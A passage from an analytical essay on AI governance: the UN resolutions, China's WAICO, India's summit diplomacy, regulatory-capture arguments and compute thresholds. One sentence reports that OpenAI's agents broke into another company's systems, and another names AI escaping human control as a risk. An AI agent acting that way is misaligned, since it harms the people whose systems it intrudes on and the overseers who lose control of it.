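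China's resolution opens by recalling the American one and the UN's development goals, and recognising that countries start from very different levels of technology. Its main request is that states help developing countries build capacity, through means including policy exchanges, training, joint research, technical assistance and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". That last phrase, an old one in UN texts, removes most of the force from the request, since a company or government that does not want to transfer anything can decline to agree to terms.

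Under the resolution, states should also provide a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, from its design through to its use. This wording expresses China's complaint about chip controls, but the United States could accept it because it names no measure or country. On the day of adoption, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told reporters that American restrictions were not in keeping with the resolution. Other passages call for a stronger voice for developing countries in AI governance and a central role for the UN.

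Like the 1986 Declaration, neither resolution is binding, and their operative clauses use verbs such as "encourages" and "calls upon". China's text does not specify an amount of money, a number of chips or a deadline.

| | US-sponsored, March 2024 | China-sponsored, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | More than 120 states, including China | More than 140 states |
| Main subject | Trustworthy AI in the service of development | Help for developing countries |
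| Digital divide | States resolve to bridge it | The central purpose |
| Human rights | States should stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | A supporting theme |
| Trade | Secondary | An open and non-discriminatory business environment |
| Military AI | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| Limits on frontier capability | None | None |

The American and Chinese resolutions differ less than the two governments do. The American resolution also discusses the digital divide at length, and the Chinese one uses the American terms "safe, secure and trustworthy" for AI. The most restrictive passage in either is the American one on human rights, which covers how states and companies use a system, whatever its size.

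Neither China nor the United States published a full account of why it joined the other's resolution, but their likely reasons can be inferred. The March resolution included development language that most poor countries wanted, did not cover military AI and had no means of enforcing its passage on human rights. Opposing it would have set China against the governments it hoped to lead. The United States had similar incentives in July. Its mission to the UN said that it had worked to strengthen China's draft and that the result furthered the approach the United States had set out in March. The United States could also maintain its old objection to any entitlement to resources, because a request for help on mutually agreed terms does not create one. Both countries gave up little by agreeing, so the consensus is weak evidence that they would agree on anything requiring larger concessions.

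### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's larger project is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which its premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reported that for a year no country formally announced that it would join. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and global governance and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

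UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the organization's launch in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he said "Every nation needs a seat at the table" and called the organization a natural development of Xi's 2023 Initiative. His presence gave it some of the UN's standing, though it is not a UN body.

Eight more governments, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November China counted 38 founding members. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing by a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, gives a fairly full list of the first 37. Of these, 16 are from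 Asia (counting Russia), 13 from Africa, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia).

No G7 country is on the list. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are also missing, although the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance counts all four as BRICS members. So are Nigeria, Mexico and Singapore. Thailand is absent too, even though its prime minister spoke at the opening of the Shanghai conference and praised China's contribution. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), 102 countries and international organisations sent official representatives to that conference, which means that many governments attended without signing.

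SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the members account for nearly half of the world's land and people. The population share is exaggerated. The 37 countries have about 40 percent of the world's people, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of their combined population.

WAICO has few powers. A Council of members makes decisions, which a Secretariat carries out, and may admit observers and set up working groups. WAICO's stated priorities are to build capacity, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN. The published descriptions mention no right to inspect a developer, license a model or punish anyone. If WAICO gains influence, it will probably do so through technical standards, which RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists first among its functions. RCC is a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, six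 of whose members signed. A ministry that adopts one country's data formats and testing rules will find it easier to buy that country's equipment next time. SESEC compares the scheme with the Belt and Road and leaves open whether it will bring real pluralism or, in practice, the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

Neither SESEC nor the Chinese ministry gives a budget or a scale of contributions. China itself made the concrete offers in Xi's speech the day after the signing. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) lists 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, application centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and an AI system for weather warnings in 30 countries. Spread over the Group of 77, the training comes to seven or eight places per country per year.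 The weather warnings may be the most useful item, since a cyclone forecast saves lives without anybody having to train a model. Nothing in the package gives a country large amounts of computing power, which many signatories hope for. *Global South Pushes Digital Sovereignty via WAICO* (Khalid, 2026), a column in Pakistan Today, lists access to sovereign compute, meaning machines under a country's own control, among the pact's aims.

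Since the summer the organisation has mostly been collecting signatures and approvals. China's legislature ratified the agreement first. On 9 November Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said that China would now work to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation for the Global South (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, "Foreign ministry welcomes more countries to join"). Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November (Казаков, 2026, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, "Agreement on the world AI organisation accepted"). Four months after its launch, WAICO could offer its members representation but little else so far.

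### Whether China speaks for them

Xi told the Shanghai conference that the world must prevent a "new historical injustice" in AI, and presented WAICO as a response to the Global South's call. An obvious objection is that China is the wrong country to make this argument, because it ranks alongside the United States on most of the measures that developing countries complain about. The developing countries' caucus is also called "the Group of 77 and China", which marks China as a partner and not quite a member.

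Chinese scholars recognize that countries in the South have different needs. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, the Fudan institute to which Yao belongs, sorts Southern governments into types. Most African Union members put development first. Southeast Asian states try to balance rules from different sides, and Brazil, India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want to shape technology and regulation for themselves. China fits none of these types well, and a single spokesman would struggle to represent even the first two.

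Some of the demands would also hurt China if applied evenly. Lula's objection to a few companies controlling AI applies to Alibaba as well as Google. A country that fears becoming a mere customer should worry about a Chinese supplier too, and Yao's report partly acknowledges this by saying that cooperation must not create new forms of technological dependency. The favourable voices in Chinese media are real but selected. China Daily's website quotes a Laotian minister and a Pakistani ambassador who look forward to what WAICO will bring, but nobody from the governments that stayed out.

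The governments that signed still had sound reasons to do so. Chinese companies give away models of a kind that American companies mostly sell, and officials such as Togo's digital minister can expect invitations to China's conferences. A small state can accept China's weather system and training places and still buy from American cloud companies. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya signed the Bletchley Declaration and then joined WAICO. They did not treat Western talks on frontier safety as hostile, or Chinese help as a reason to stay away from those talks.

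Whether developing countries' interests match China's depends on the kind of restraint. A rule against releasing the weights of powerful models would hurt both DeepSeek and Cavince's programmer in Nairobi, so China and Kenya would have nearly the same complaint. But a compute threshold for the largest training runs could keep China from catching up with the United States, while Kenya would lose only the later and better models that somebody else might have sold or given it. That loss could be large if those models would have led to a cure for malaria, and Kenya's government might reasonably resent having no say in the decision. Even so, Kenya could settle for guaranteed access to whatever the rule still allowed, whereas China could not because it wants to build the models itself.

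## India between development claims and frontier safety

India wants to build its own models, as China does, but like Kenya it would need imported chips. In July 2025 its government joined the other BRICS members in a statement on AI. According to D’Auria, writing for the Brazilian hosts, the statement gives every country the right to benefit from, develop and use AI, whatever its stage of economic development. That is a plainer claim to a right to develop AI than China's own Action Plan, which came out three weeks later and does not include an equal right for every country. Yet India has also signed a Western-led warning about frontier AI and joined an American supply-chain group, and it did not join WAICO when China launched it.

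### From Bletchley to Paris

India signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier risk in November 2023. A month later it hosted the yearly summit of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly rich democracies that pools research on AI policy and does not include China. India also chaired the group through 2024. In the summit's declaration, ministers asked for fair access to computing power and data, so India was already using a largely Western forum to press a developing country's demand.

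Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi and French President Emmanuel Macron co-chaired an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Modi argued that governing AI also means making sure everyone has access to it, especially in the Global South. India and China signed the summit's closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

The AI summits initially focused on catastrophic risk, but by Paris they were mostly about investment and inclusion. India pushed for this change, as did the United States, whose vice president, JD Vance, told the Paris meeting to talk about opportunity instead of safety. The change suited India, which was to host the next summit.

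### The New Delhi summit

The AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026 and was the first of the series in a developing country. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, from the American think tank IAPS, reports delegates from more than 100 countries and over 20 heads of state. The host decides who comes, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit* points out, and India invited China. Relations between the two countries had been bad since a deadly border clash in 2020 and had only begun to recover after Modi met Xi in 2025, according to New Kerala's *China to Join India's AI Summit as Bilateral Ties Show Thaw* (2026).

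India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as supporters of the summit's declaration. The countries include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran. Pakistan, India's neighbour and rival, is not on the list, and neither are South Africa and Nigeria. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that Pakistan was among the first countries to sign the WAICO agreement in July.

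Many governments could agree to the declaration because it places no obligations on them. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. The declaration recognises the importance of making AI resources cheaper and easier to get, so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy AI", and takes note of a non-binding charter on spreading those resources. This is close to the 2025 BRICS statement, but it leaves out the right to develop AI. The United States could sign the declaration without that right, to which it has always objected.

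The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the declaration. A short passage on secure and trusted AI recognises "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policies that leave room for innovation. IAPS notes that the text never refers to frontier AI, although the Bletchley and Seoul declarations both addressed it.

The companies also promised less than they had in Seoul in 2024, when they committed to define intolerable risks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. In New Delhi they promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. IAPS is right to call this a retreat on severe risks, though several companies never published the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. Testing in more languages does have some safety value, since a model that refuses a dangerous request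 in English may answer it in Hindi.

The American delegation made a version of the developing countries' own argument. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), the White House's science and technology director said that a focus on safety and speculative risks protects incumbents and "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". He also said that his government totally rejects global governance of AI. He proposed that countries adopt American chips, models and infrastructure under their own control, with help from American development lenders and a new corps of technical volunteers. Governments in the Global South could therefore hear from American officials that safety rules hold them back, and from Chinese officials that the United States does, with each side offering an alternative that it supplies itself.

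China kept a lower profile than it had in Paris. I-AIIG (2026), a Tsinghua University institute that sent experts to the summit, reports that Chen Jiachang, the vice minister of science and technology, presented Xi's 2023 Initiative, promised support for AI development in the Global South, and acknowledged risks that countries must handle together. IAPS adds that he did not mention WAICO, and suggests that the Chinese New Year may explain the small delegation. One of the Tsinghua researchers took part in an official side event on the science of frontier safety, co-hosted by the Brookings Institution. American and Chinese specialists therefore discussed frontier risk in New Delhi, but their governments did not include it in the declaration.

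Brookings considers the American endorsement noteworthy because the United States had refused to sign in Paris. India may have left out frontier risk to get that endorsement, or because its government had little interest in the subject. Its domestic policy suggests that lack of interest was at least part of the reason.

### Guidelines, a safety institute and cheap chips

India's technology ministry, MeitY, released its national AI policy, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), on 5 November 2025, three months before the summit. One of its seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", puts responsible innovation ahead of caution, other things being equal. The guidelines rely on existing laws and do not call for a new AI law. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines With Deliberate Focus On Enabling Innovation* (2025) also emphasizes innovation in its title. LexisNexis'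 *India’s new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) notes that the drafting committee had substantially changed the text since a first version that January.

"Restraint" in that principle means regulation in general. The drafters were thinking about Indian start-ups and banks, and nobody had asked them about a compute threshold or a pause, so the phrase is weak evidence of how India would respond to a proposal for either. It does show a general reluctance to regulate, which such a proposal would face.

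According to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, the same policy gives a role to an AI Safety Institute, alongside a governance group and an expert committee. India had no such institute in November 2024, when Kenya and nine other members founded an international network of them, but it announced one two months later. The institute works through Indian universities and research bodies. The foreword to the guidelines covers algorithmic bias and the protection of vulnerable groups. These are real concerns in a country that uses software to distribute welfare payments, but Britain and the United States set up their institutes in response to different dangers.

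The government has put far more effort into computing power. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion). Private data-centre companies supply the chips, and the state pays part of the rent. By the end of 2025 the government counted about 38,000 chips in the scheme. Start-ups and universities could rent one for around 65 rupees (about 70 US cents) an hour, well below commercial rates.

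IANS's *India advances to Global AI power status with innovative governance model* (2026) relays a report that calls India an emerging major player partly because of these shared facilities. The facilities are small by frontier standards. xAI's Colossus in the United States had 200,000 chips in March 2025, all used by a single company, while India's chips are of mixed types and spread across many sites.

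India's 38,000 chips are still enough to make a compute threshold less remote for India than for Kenya. If all of them were as fast as Nvidia's H100, which does about 10^15 operations a second, and ran one job at 40 percent of that speed, they would perform 1.5 × 10^19 operations a second and reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about eight days. Nobody could really run them that way, because the machines are scattered. But a government that plans to keep adding chips has to ask whether a threshold set today would cover an Indian model in a few years.

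### American chips and a Chinese neighbour

India gets most of its computing power from the United States. Bhandari (2026) writes in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that India's capacity depends on Nvidia's and Google's processors and that computing power is the main constraint on its model builders. American cloud companies also provide much of the money. The Asia Society Policy Institute puts new investment in India by Amazon and Microsoft alone at more than $50 billion.

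India learned what this dependence could mean in January 2025, when the Biden administration's last big chip rule sorted countries into tiers and put India in the second, where buyers of advanced chips needed a licence. The rule ranked India below America's closest allies even though India was a friendly country with no frontier developer. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, and Kratsios reminded his hosts of it in New Delhi, blaming his predecessors for the "supposed second tier".

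The next offer was Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips. India did not sign the group's declaration in December 2025. It was invited in January and signed on 20 February, alongside its own summit, together with a bilateral statement on an "India-US AI Opportunity Partnership", according to Gulf Today (2026). Bhandari counts seven mentions of artificial intelligence in the declaration and one of semiconductors, and reads the group as a way to spread American technology and keep Chinese technology out. Pax Silica promises trusted partners access to the full range of American AI technology, and at the time it attached no licensing requirement.

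Bhandari thought that India would need an assurance that the United States would not withdraw the technology arbitrarily. He was right to worry. When Washington barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models that June, Indians were foreigners too, Pax Silica or not. For India this is a commercial danger as well as a diplomatic one. Its software and outsourcing companies employ more than five million people and sell mainly to American and European clients, who may go elsewhere if an Indian supplier cannot use the best tools. (The same companies might quietly welcome a slower frontier, because it would give them longer to retrain staff whose work AI can now do. Indian officials have not made that argument.)

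India cannot easily turn to Chinese suppliers instead. After 20 Indian soldiers died in the 2020 clash with China, India banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps, and it has kept Huawei out of its new telephone networks. Indian companies would still like cheap Chinese hardware, but Bhandari observes that American export controls have left China so short of chips that its manufacturers serve their home market first. The controls on China have therefore narrowed India's choices too.

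India objected to second-class status long before AI. Since 1968 it has refused to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all others, though it later accepted special terms that let it take part in nuclear trade. This history suggests that India would object more strongly to an AI treaty that permanently gave some members more rights than others than to one that limited every country.

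### Whether India is a bridge

The endorsement list supports the view that India is a bridge between the camps. In NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute says that India rejects the idea of AI as a race between the United States and China more confidently than anyone else. Getting both countries to sign the same text was an achievement, since the United States had refused in Paris. But neither side made a commitment to the other in the text, and India joined an American supply group the same week.

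The other reading is that India takes what it can from each side. This explains Pax Silica well, but not WAICO, the Chinese organisation, which India did not sign up to in July. A country that only collected benefits would have joined, as Indonesia did while keeping its Western ties. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion column, suggests security concerns and geopolitical alignment as possible reasons India stayed out, and warns that India risks isolation. The most likely explanation is rivalry. India would accept Chinese guests at its own summit, but joining a body based in Shanghai would concede that China leads the Global South.

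India also chaired BRICS in 2026, a forum that includes China but not the United States. At the leaders' summit in New Delhi in September, Xi proposed an open-source AI community for the members. Jagran's *BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन* (2026) ("China will give BRICS open-source AI") reported that India had yet to respond. Chinese analysts interviewed for Deng's *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op* (2026) said the two countries had common interests but needed more political trust.

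South Africa made the most concrete safety proposal reported from the summit. According to Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026), President Cyril Ramaphosa asked BRICS to set up an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI. He also wanted mandatory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that grow stronger as capability increases, and investment in developing countries' own AI capacity. This request from a developing country for both frontier-style safeguards and access might be one way to bring the camps together.

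The leaders' declaration was more conventional. In *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, 朱 (2026) mentions only that it recognized AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and development. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, a column in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, MK (2026) grants that the declaration also dealt with safety and security but complains that it offered no restraint on frontier development. The complaint is a little unfair because the leaders adopted the text on the day Amodei's essay appeared, though they had known since July that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems.

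MK wants India to propose a temporary, verifiable pause, with independent evaluators inside the frontier companies and agreed capability thresholds that trigger more testing or a halt. He adds that a pause must not become a way for American and Chinese companies to preserve their lead. From India's perspective, China is one of the countries whose lead restraint might protect.

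## The argument that safety rules protect those already ahead

MK's worry that a pause could preserve the lead of American and Chinese companies is a recent form of an old argument in economics. In 1841 the German economist Friedrich List accused Britain of growing rich behind tariffs and then preaching free trade to other countries. He likened this to climbing to the top and kicking away the ladder. In *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), the South Korean economist Ha-Joon Chang argued that rich countries were doing the same by pressing poor countries to give up tariffs and subsidies that the rich ones had once used.

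### The tariff record

*Kicking Away the Ladder*, a shorter version of Chang's argument from Foreign Policy In Focus, gives the tariff figures. Britain taxed imported manufactures at 45 to 55 percent in 1820, about two generations into its Industrial Revolution, and had stopped taxing them by 1875. The United States charged 35 to 45 percent in 1820 and still charged 44 percent in 1913, when it already had the world's largest economy. By 1950, when it was urging other countries to open their markets, its rate had fallen to 14 percent. Alexander Hamilton, the first US treasury secretary, had explained the reasoning in 1791, arguing that some industries could eventually compete with foreign ones but would never get started unless the government covered their early losses.

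High tariffs coincided with fast growth in these figures, but that does not prove that one caused the other. In a review of *Kicking Away the Ladder*, the trade historian Douglas Irwin (2004) pointed out that America also had a literate population, widely owned land, stable government and a huge, tariff-free internal market. He cited research by Stephen Broadberry showing that America overtook Britain largely by raising productivity in services, not in manufacturing. Chang had also looked only at countries that succeeded. Irwin compared this to a doctor who finds smokers among long-lived people but never checks whether smoking was more common among those who died young.

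Later research has not settled the matter. In *The Bairoch hypothesis (or the “tariff-growth paradox” of the late 19th century)*, Pseudoerasmus (2016) describes a study that linked higher tariffs to faster growth in ten rich countries between 1875 and 1913, and reports that Irwin attributed the link to a few fast-growing settler economies. In *Did Tariffs Make American Manufacturing Great?*, Klein and Meissner (2024) conclude that American tariffs may have lowered productivity by weakening foreign competition and drawing in small, inefficient firms.

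The best evidence for Chang's argument comes from France. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, Juhász (2018) used the Napoleonic Wars as a natural experiment, since the fighting cut some French regions off from British trade more than others for reasons unrelated to their industry. The better-protected regions built up more mechanised cotton spinning and kept more of it in the long run, though their lead in industrial output per head had disappeared by the late nineteenth century. In an interview with the American Economic Association (2017), Juhász said such arguments work only for countries behind the technological frontier. China and India are in that position in AI, so her finding supports their case more than it would support an American steelmaker's.

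List's ladder image fits AI imperfectly. Britain gave up tariffs once its manufacturers no longer needed them, whereas a company at the AI frontier has to keep training better models to stay there, so a limit on training restricts the leader too. Irwin's other objection to Chang also applies to AI. He argued that trade rules left developing countries plenty of freedom, since one article of the main trade agreement lets them protect selected industries. Likewise, an AI rule can only kick away the ladder if it binds the follower. Chip controls have a closer parallel in Chang's account. Countries at the frontier restricted exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, and their rivals responded with smuggling and industrial espionage.

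### The charge of regulatory capture

Inside the United States, critics call the same suspicion regulatory capture. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, argues that tighter regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. In October 2023, Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's deep-learning team, said that large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI. That month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Both had interests of their own, since Ng ran a fund that invests in start-ups and Meta was giving away the weights of its models.

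In late November 2026, David Sacks called Amodei's plan for frontier AI legislation obvious "regulatory capture", according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability, which makes a company pay for harm after it happens, to official approval beforehand. Liability costs a careful start-up little at first. But a company with $20 million can't pay for a billion-dollar disaster, so it has less reason than Google to fear a lawsuit.

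Some people who want strong regulation distrust the AI companies too. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for thinking that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

### How a rule can keep rivals out

Fixed costs are the simplest mechanism. Suppose that compliance with a safety rule costs $10 million for testing, security and staff, whatever the size of the model. That is 1 percent of a billion-dollar training budget and half of a $20 million one. The smaller developer must raise half as much money again or train a much weaker model. Sacks made this point about Amodei's plan, saying that big laboratories can absorb fixed costs but that the approach fails for the many small custom models that businesses now use. (The $10 million is an invented figure. Publishing a safety plan would cost far less, and protecting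 a company from foreign spies might cost far more.)

Waiting for a licence costs money too. A start-up that has $20 million and spends $2 million a month uses up $6 million, nearly a third of its funds, during a three-month review. The delay also hurts an established company, because it gives rivals time to catch up, but that company can sell its previous model in the meantime and is unlikely to go bankrupt.

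Limits on open weights can exclude even well-funded developers. If a rule requires developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, a company that keeps its model on its own servers can comply by switching it off, but a developer that has published the weights cannot withdraw the copies on thousands of other people's machines. The requirement may be reasonable for a model that helps users make pathogens, but it would still favour the business model of Anthropic and OpenAI over that of Moonshot and DeepSeek.

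The last mechanism is influence over the regulator. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), five to ten American firms produce the country's frontier systems, and the methods for identifying and measuring the risks are uncertain and disputed. An official deciding what a sensible test looks like has few people to ask outside those firms. If the official adopts one company's testing methods as the standard, that company already complies, while its rivals have to rebuild their own.

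*Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as a warning. The board regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new trunk carrier, as large long-distance airlines were called. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also uses aviation as a model, but it refers to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies that aircraft are safe to fly. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could serve a route and what they could charge, so keeping competitors out was part of its job. A regulator that only tests for specified dangers has less power to exclude competitors, though an expensive enough test can also keep them out.

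Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, gives some evidence of what an incumbent asks for. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the bill would let outside evaluators certify themselves and would require the government to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The court would have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer. The bill would also override several state laws on frontier AI. Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests won out over its safety concerns. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised changes.

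Critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture both for asking for too much regulation and for asking for too little. Both kinds of capture exist, but they work differently. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI wrote that auditors under the draft would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. If so, the audits would provide little protection against a dangerous model and would do little to keep out start-ups, which could easily afford them.

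### What a high threshold does

A compute threshold can spare small developers the burden if legislators set it high enough. Anthropic's draft set it at 10^25 operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), and Sacks objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A rough cost estimate supports him. On Nvidia H100s running at 40 percent of full speed, 10^25 operations take roughly 7 million chip-hours, which cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. Reaching 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would cost about $140 million.

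The table applies the invented $10 million compliance cost to the same two developers, assuming each spends its whole budget on one training run.

| Who must comply | Developer with $1 billion | Developer with $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $10 million (1%) | $10 million (50%) |
| Anyone above 10^25 operations | $10 million (1%) | $10 million (50%) |
| Anyone above 10^26 operations | $10 million (1%) | Nothing |

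At the higher threshold, the small developer has a slight cost advantage over the large one. A post archived by The Code gives Anthropic's side of the argument, which is that the company tries to make proposals that slow frontier developers and favour small ones. That description fits SB 53 but is a rather poor fit for the draft's 10^25 threshold.

A revenue condition gives start-ups further protection. Lawfare notes that Amodei cites SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which tie their requirements to annual revenue of $500 million or more, and that start-ups dispute whether this shields them. One reason for doubt is that start-ups mostly build on other companies' models. If a rule makes those models more expensive, or leads a large company to stop publishing weights, it can hurt start-ups that aren't subject to it.

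Whether Sacks's worry about small custom models is justified also depends on how the law is written. Most of these models are adapted from a larger one, and a law could attribute the larger model's training to whoever adapts it. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 avoid this in most cases. They treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and customisation rarely uses close to that much.

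### From companies to countries

A rule that protects Anthropic from American start-ups does not by itself protect the United States from Chinese competition. DeepSeek can keep training models in Hangzhou whatever Congress requires of companies in California, and it may even gain, because the rule would remove some American competitors and slow the others. Sacks's complaint therefore gives limited support to Beijing's, although Sacks and Beijing both use the language of monopoly. It would give more support only if something else also held DeepSeek back, such as the export controls that Amodei (2026) keeps in his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

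Governments can also pay costs that start-ups cannot. The hypothetical $10 million cost is less than 1 percent of the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, which already subsidises chips and could subsidise safety tests. Kenya would find this harder, but it has no frontier developer that would need the tests.

Laws can reach foreign developers through access to markets. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever it was trained. Yet DeepSeek's V3, the base for the R1 model that made the company famous in January 2025, stayed well below the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. By the company's own figures, V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that makes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Epoch AI estimated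 that Large 2, a 2024 model from the French company Mistral, took about twice the threshold. On those numbers, the threshold covered a European company's model but not its Chinese rival's. Some larger models that Chinese companies have trained since then probably exceed it.

Few developers in countries trailing in AI come near the fullest requirements of California's SB 53, which apply only to companies above both 10^26 operations of training compute and $500 million in revenue. Alibaba easily exceeds the revenue threshold and may reach the compute threshold, but a start-up in Nairobi or Bengaluru is far below both. The law mostly requires companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, so nobody needs California's permission to train a model.

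India is the borderline case at a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Subsidised chips there rent for about 70 cents an hour each, so a training run of that size would cost an Indian start-up around $5 million if all the chips were H100s. A treaty that copied this threshold from the EU could soon cover such a company, even though its model might be years behind the frontier.

For China, trust is a bigger problem than money. If a rule required every developer to admit outside evaluators, an American company would probably be opening its model to other Americans, but a Chinese company might have to open its model to Americans too. A similar problem exists in civil aviation. China's regulator certified the C919 airliner in 2022, and Europe's was still examining it three years later. European officials had legitimate reasons to check a new aircraft, but Airbus and Boeing kept a market to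 themselves in the meantime.

### Telling a moat from a safety rule

A genuine safety rule can also protect incumbents, so showing that a company benefits from a rule is not enough to condemn it. It helps to look at whom the rule burdens. If it burdens a hospital's small custom model as heavily as a system that can break into computer networks, safety is a poor explanation for it. SB 53 fares better on this test than a ban on all open weights would. Its heaviest duties fall on the richest developers, while a ban would deprive programmers in poor countries of useful models as well as dangerous ones.

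The case for exempting small developers depends on danger rising with spending, which may stop being true. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially those that people can download and strip of safeguards. If a $5 million training run could one day produce a model that helps to build a biological weapon, the exemption would have to end. Governments or the largest companies could then pay for the tests, so that small developers faced the same tests as large ones without spending half their budgets on them.

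Another sign of whether a rule protects those already ahead is which developers it restrains first. A limit that takes effect at a capability nobody has reached restrains the leader first, because the leader gets there first. A licence required only of new entrants, with an exemption for models already on sale, restrains the leader's challengers instead. Amodei's proposed wait before a new model may help build its successor would restrain the frontier companies first. But the export controls he wants to keep already restrict China, so his proposals as a whole look less favourable to a Chinese official applying this test than to an American start-up.

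A safety rule should also loosen when the risk falls. If better safeguards make a class of models harmless, the regulator should be able to exempt those models without the incumbents' consent. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold, and SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year. A fixed computing threshold tends to become more restrictive over time, because computing gets cheaper and poorer developers reach it. But the same amount of computation also produces a more capable model each year, so raising the threshold automatically could exempt models that are becoming more dangerous. A regulator would have to test what models at the threshold can do before changing it, and a state that is behind in AI will want its own experts involved in those tests.

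## The case that restraint protects trailing states too

A state that is behind in AI might gain from a safety rule even if the rule also protects the companies ahead of it. Advocates of restraint worry most about AI systems that escape human control, engineered pandemics and AI-run cyberattacks, and all three can harm countries that had no part in causing them. A cyberattack did this before modern AI, in May 2017, when North Korean hackers released a computer worm called WannaCry that reached about 150 countries within days. The worm used an attack method that the US National Security Agency had developed and failed to keep secret, and India was among the countries hit hardest. Indians would have been better off if the agency had never built the tool or had guarded it better.

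### When a trailing state gains

Suppose a limit on frontier AI lowers the chance of a disaster by *d*, the disaster would do a country harm worth *L*, and the country loses *C* because the limit prevents or delays some of AI's benefits. The country gains from the limit if *d* × *L* is greater than *C*.

A country that produces $100 billion a year and expects AI to add $1 billion a year to that would lose about $2 billion from a two-year delay. If the disaster would cost $20 billion, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than 10 percentage points, a large reduction for any policy to achieve. If the disaster would cost $400 billion, or four years' output, a cut of just over half a percentage point is enough. The argument therefore depends heavily on the harm being very large.

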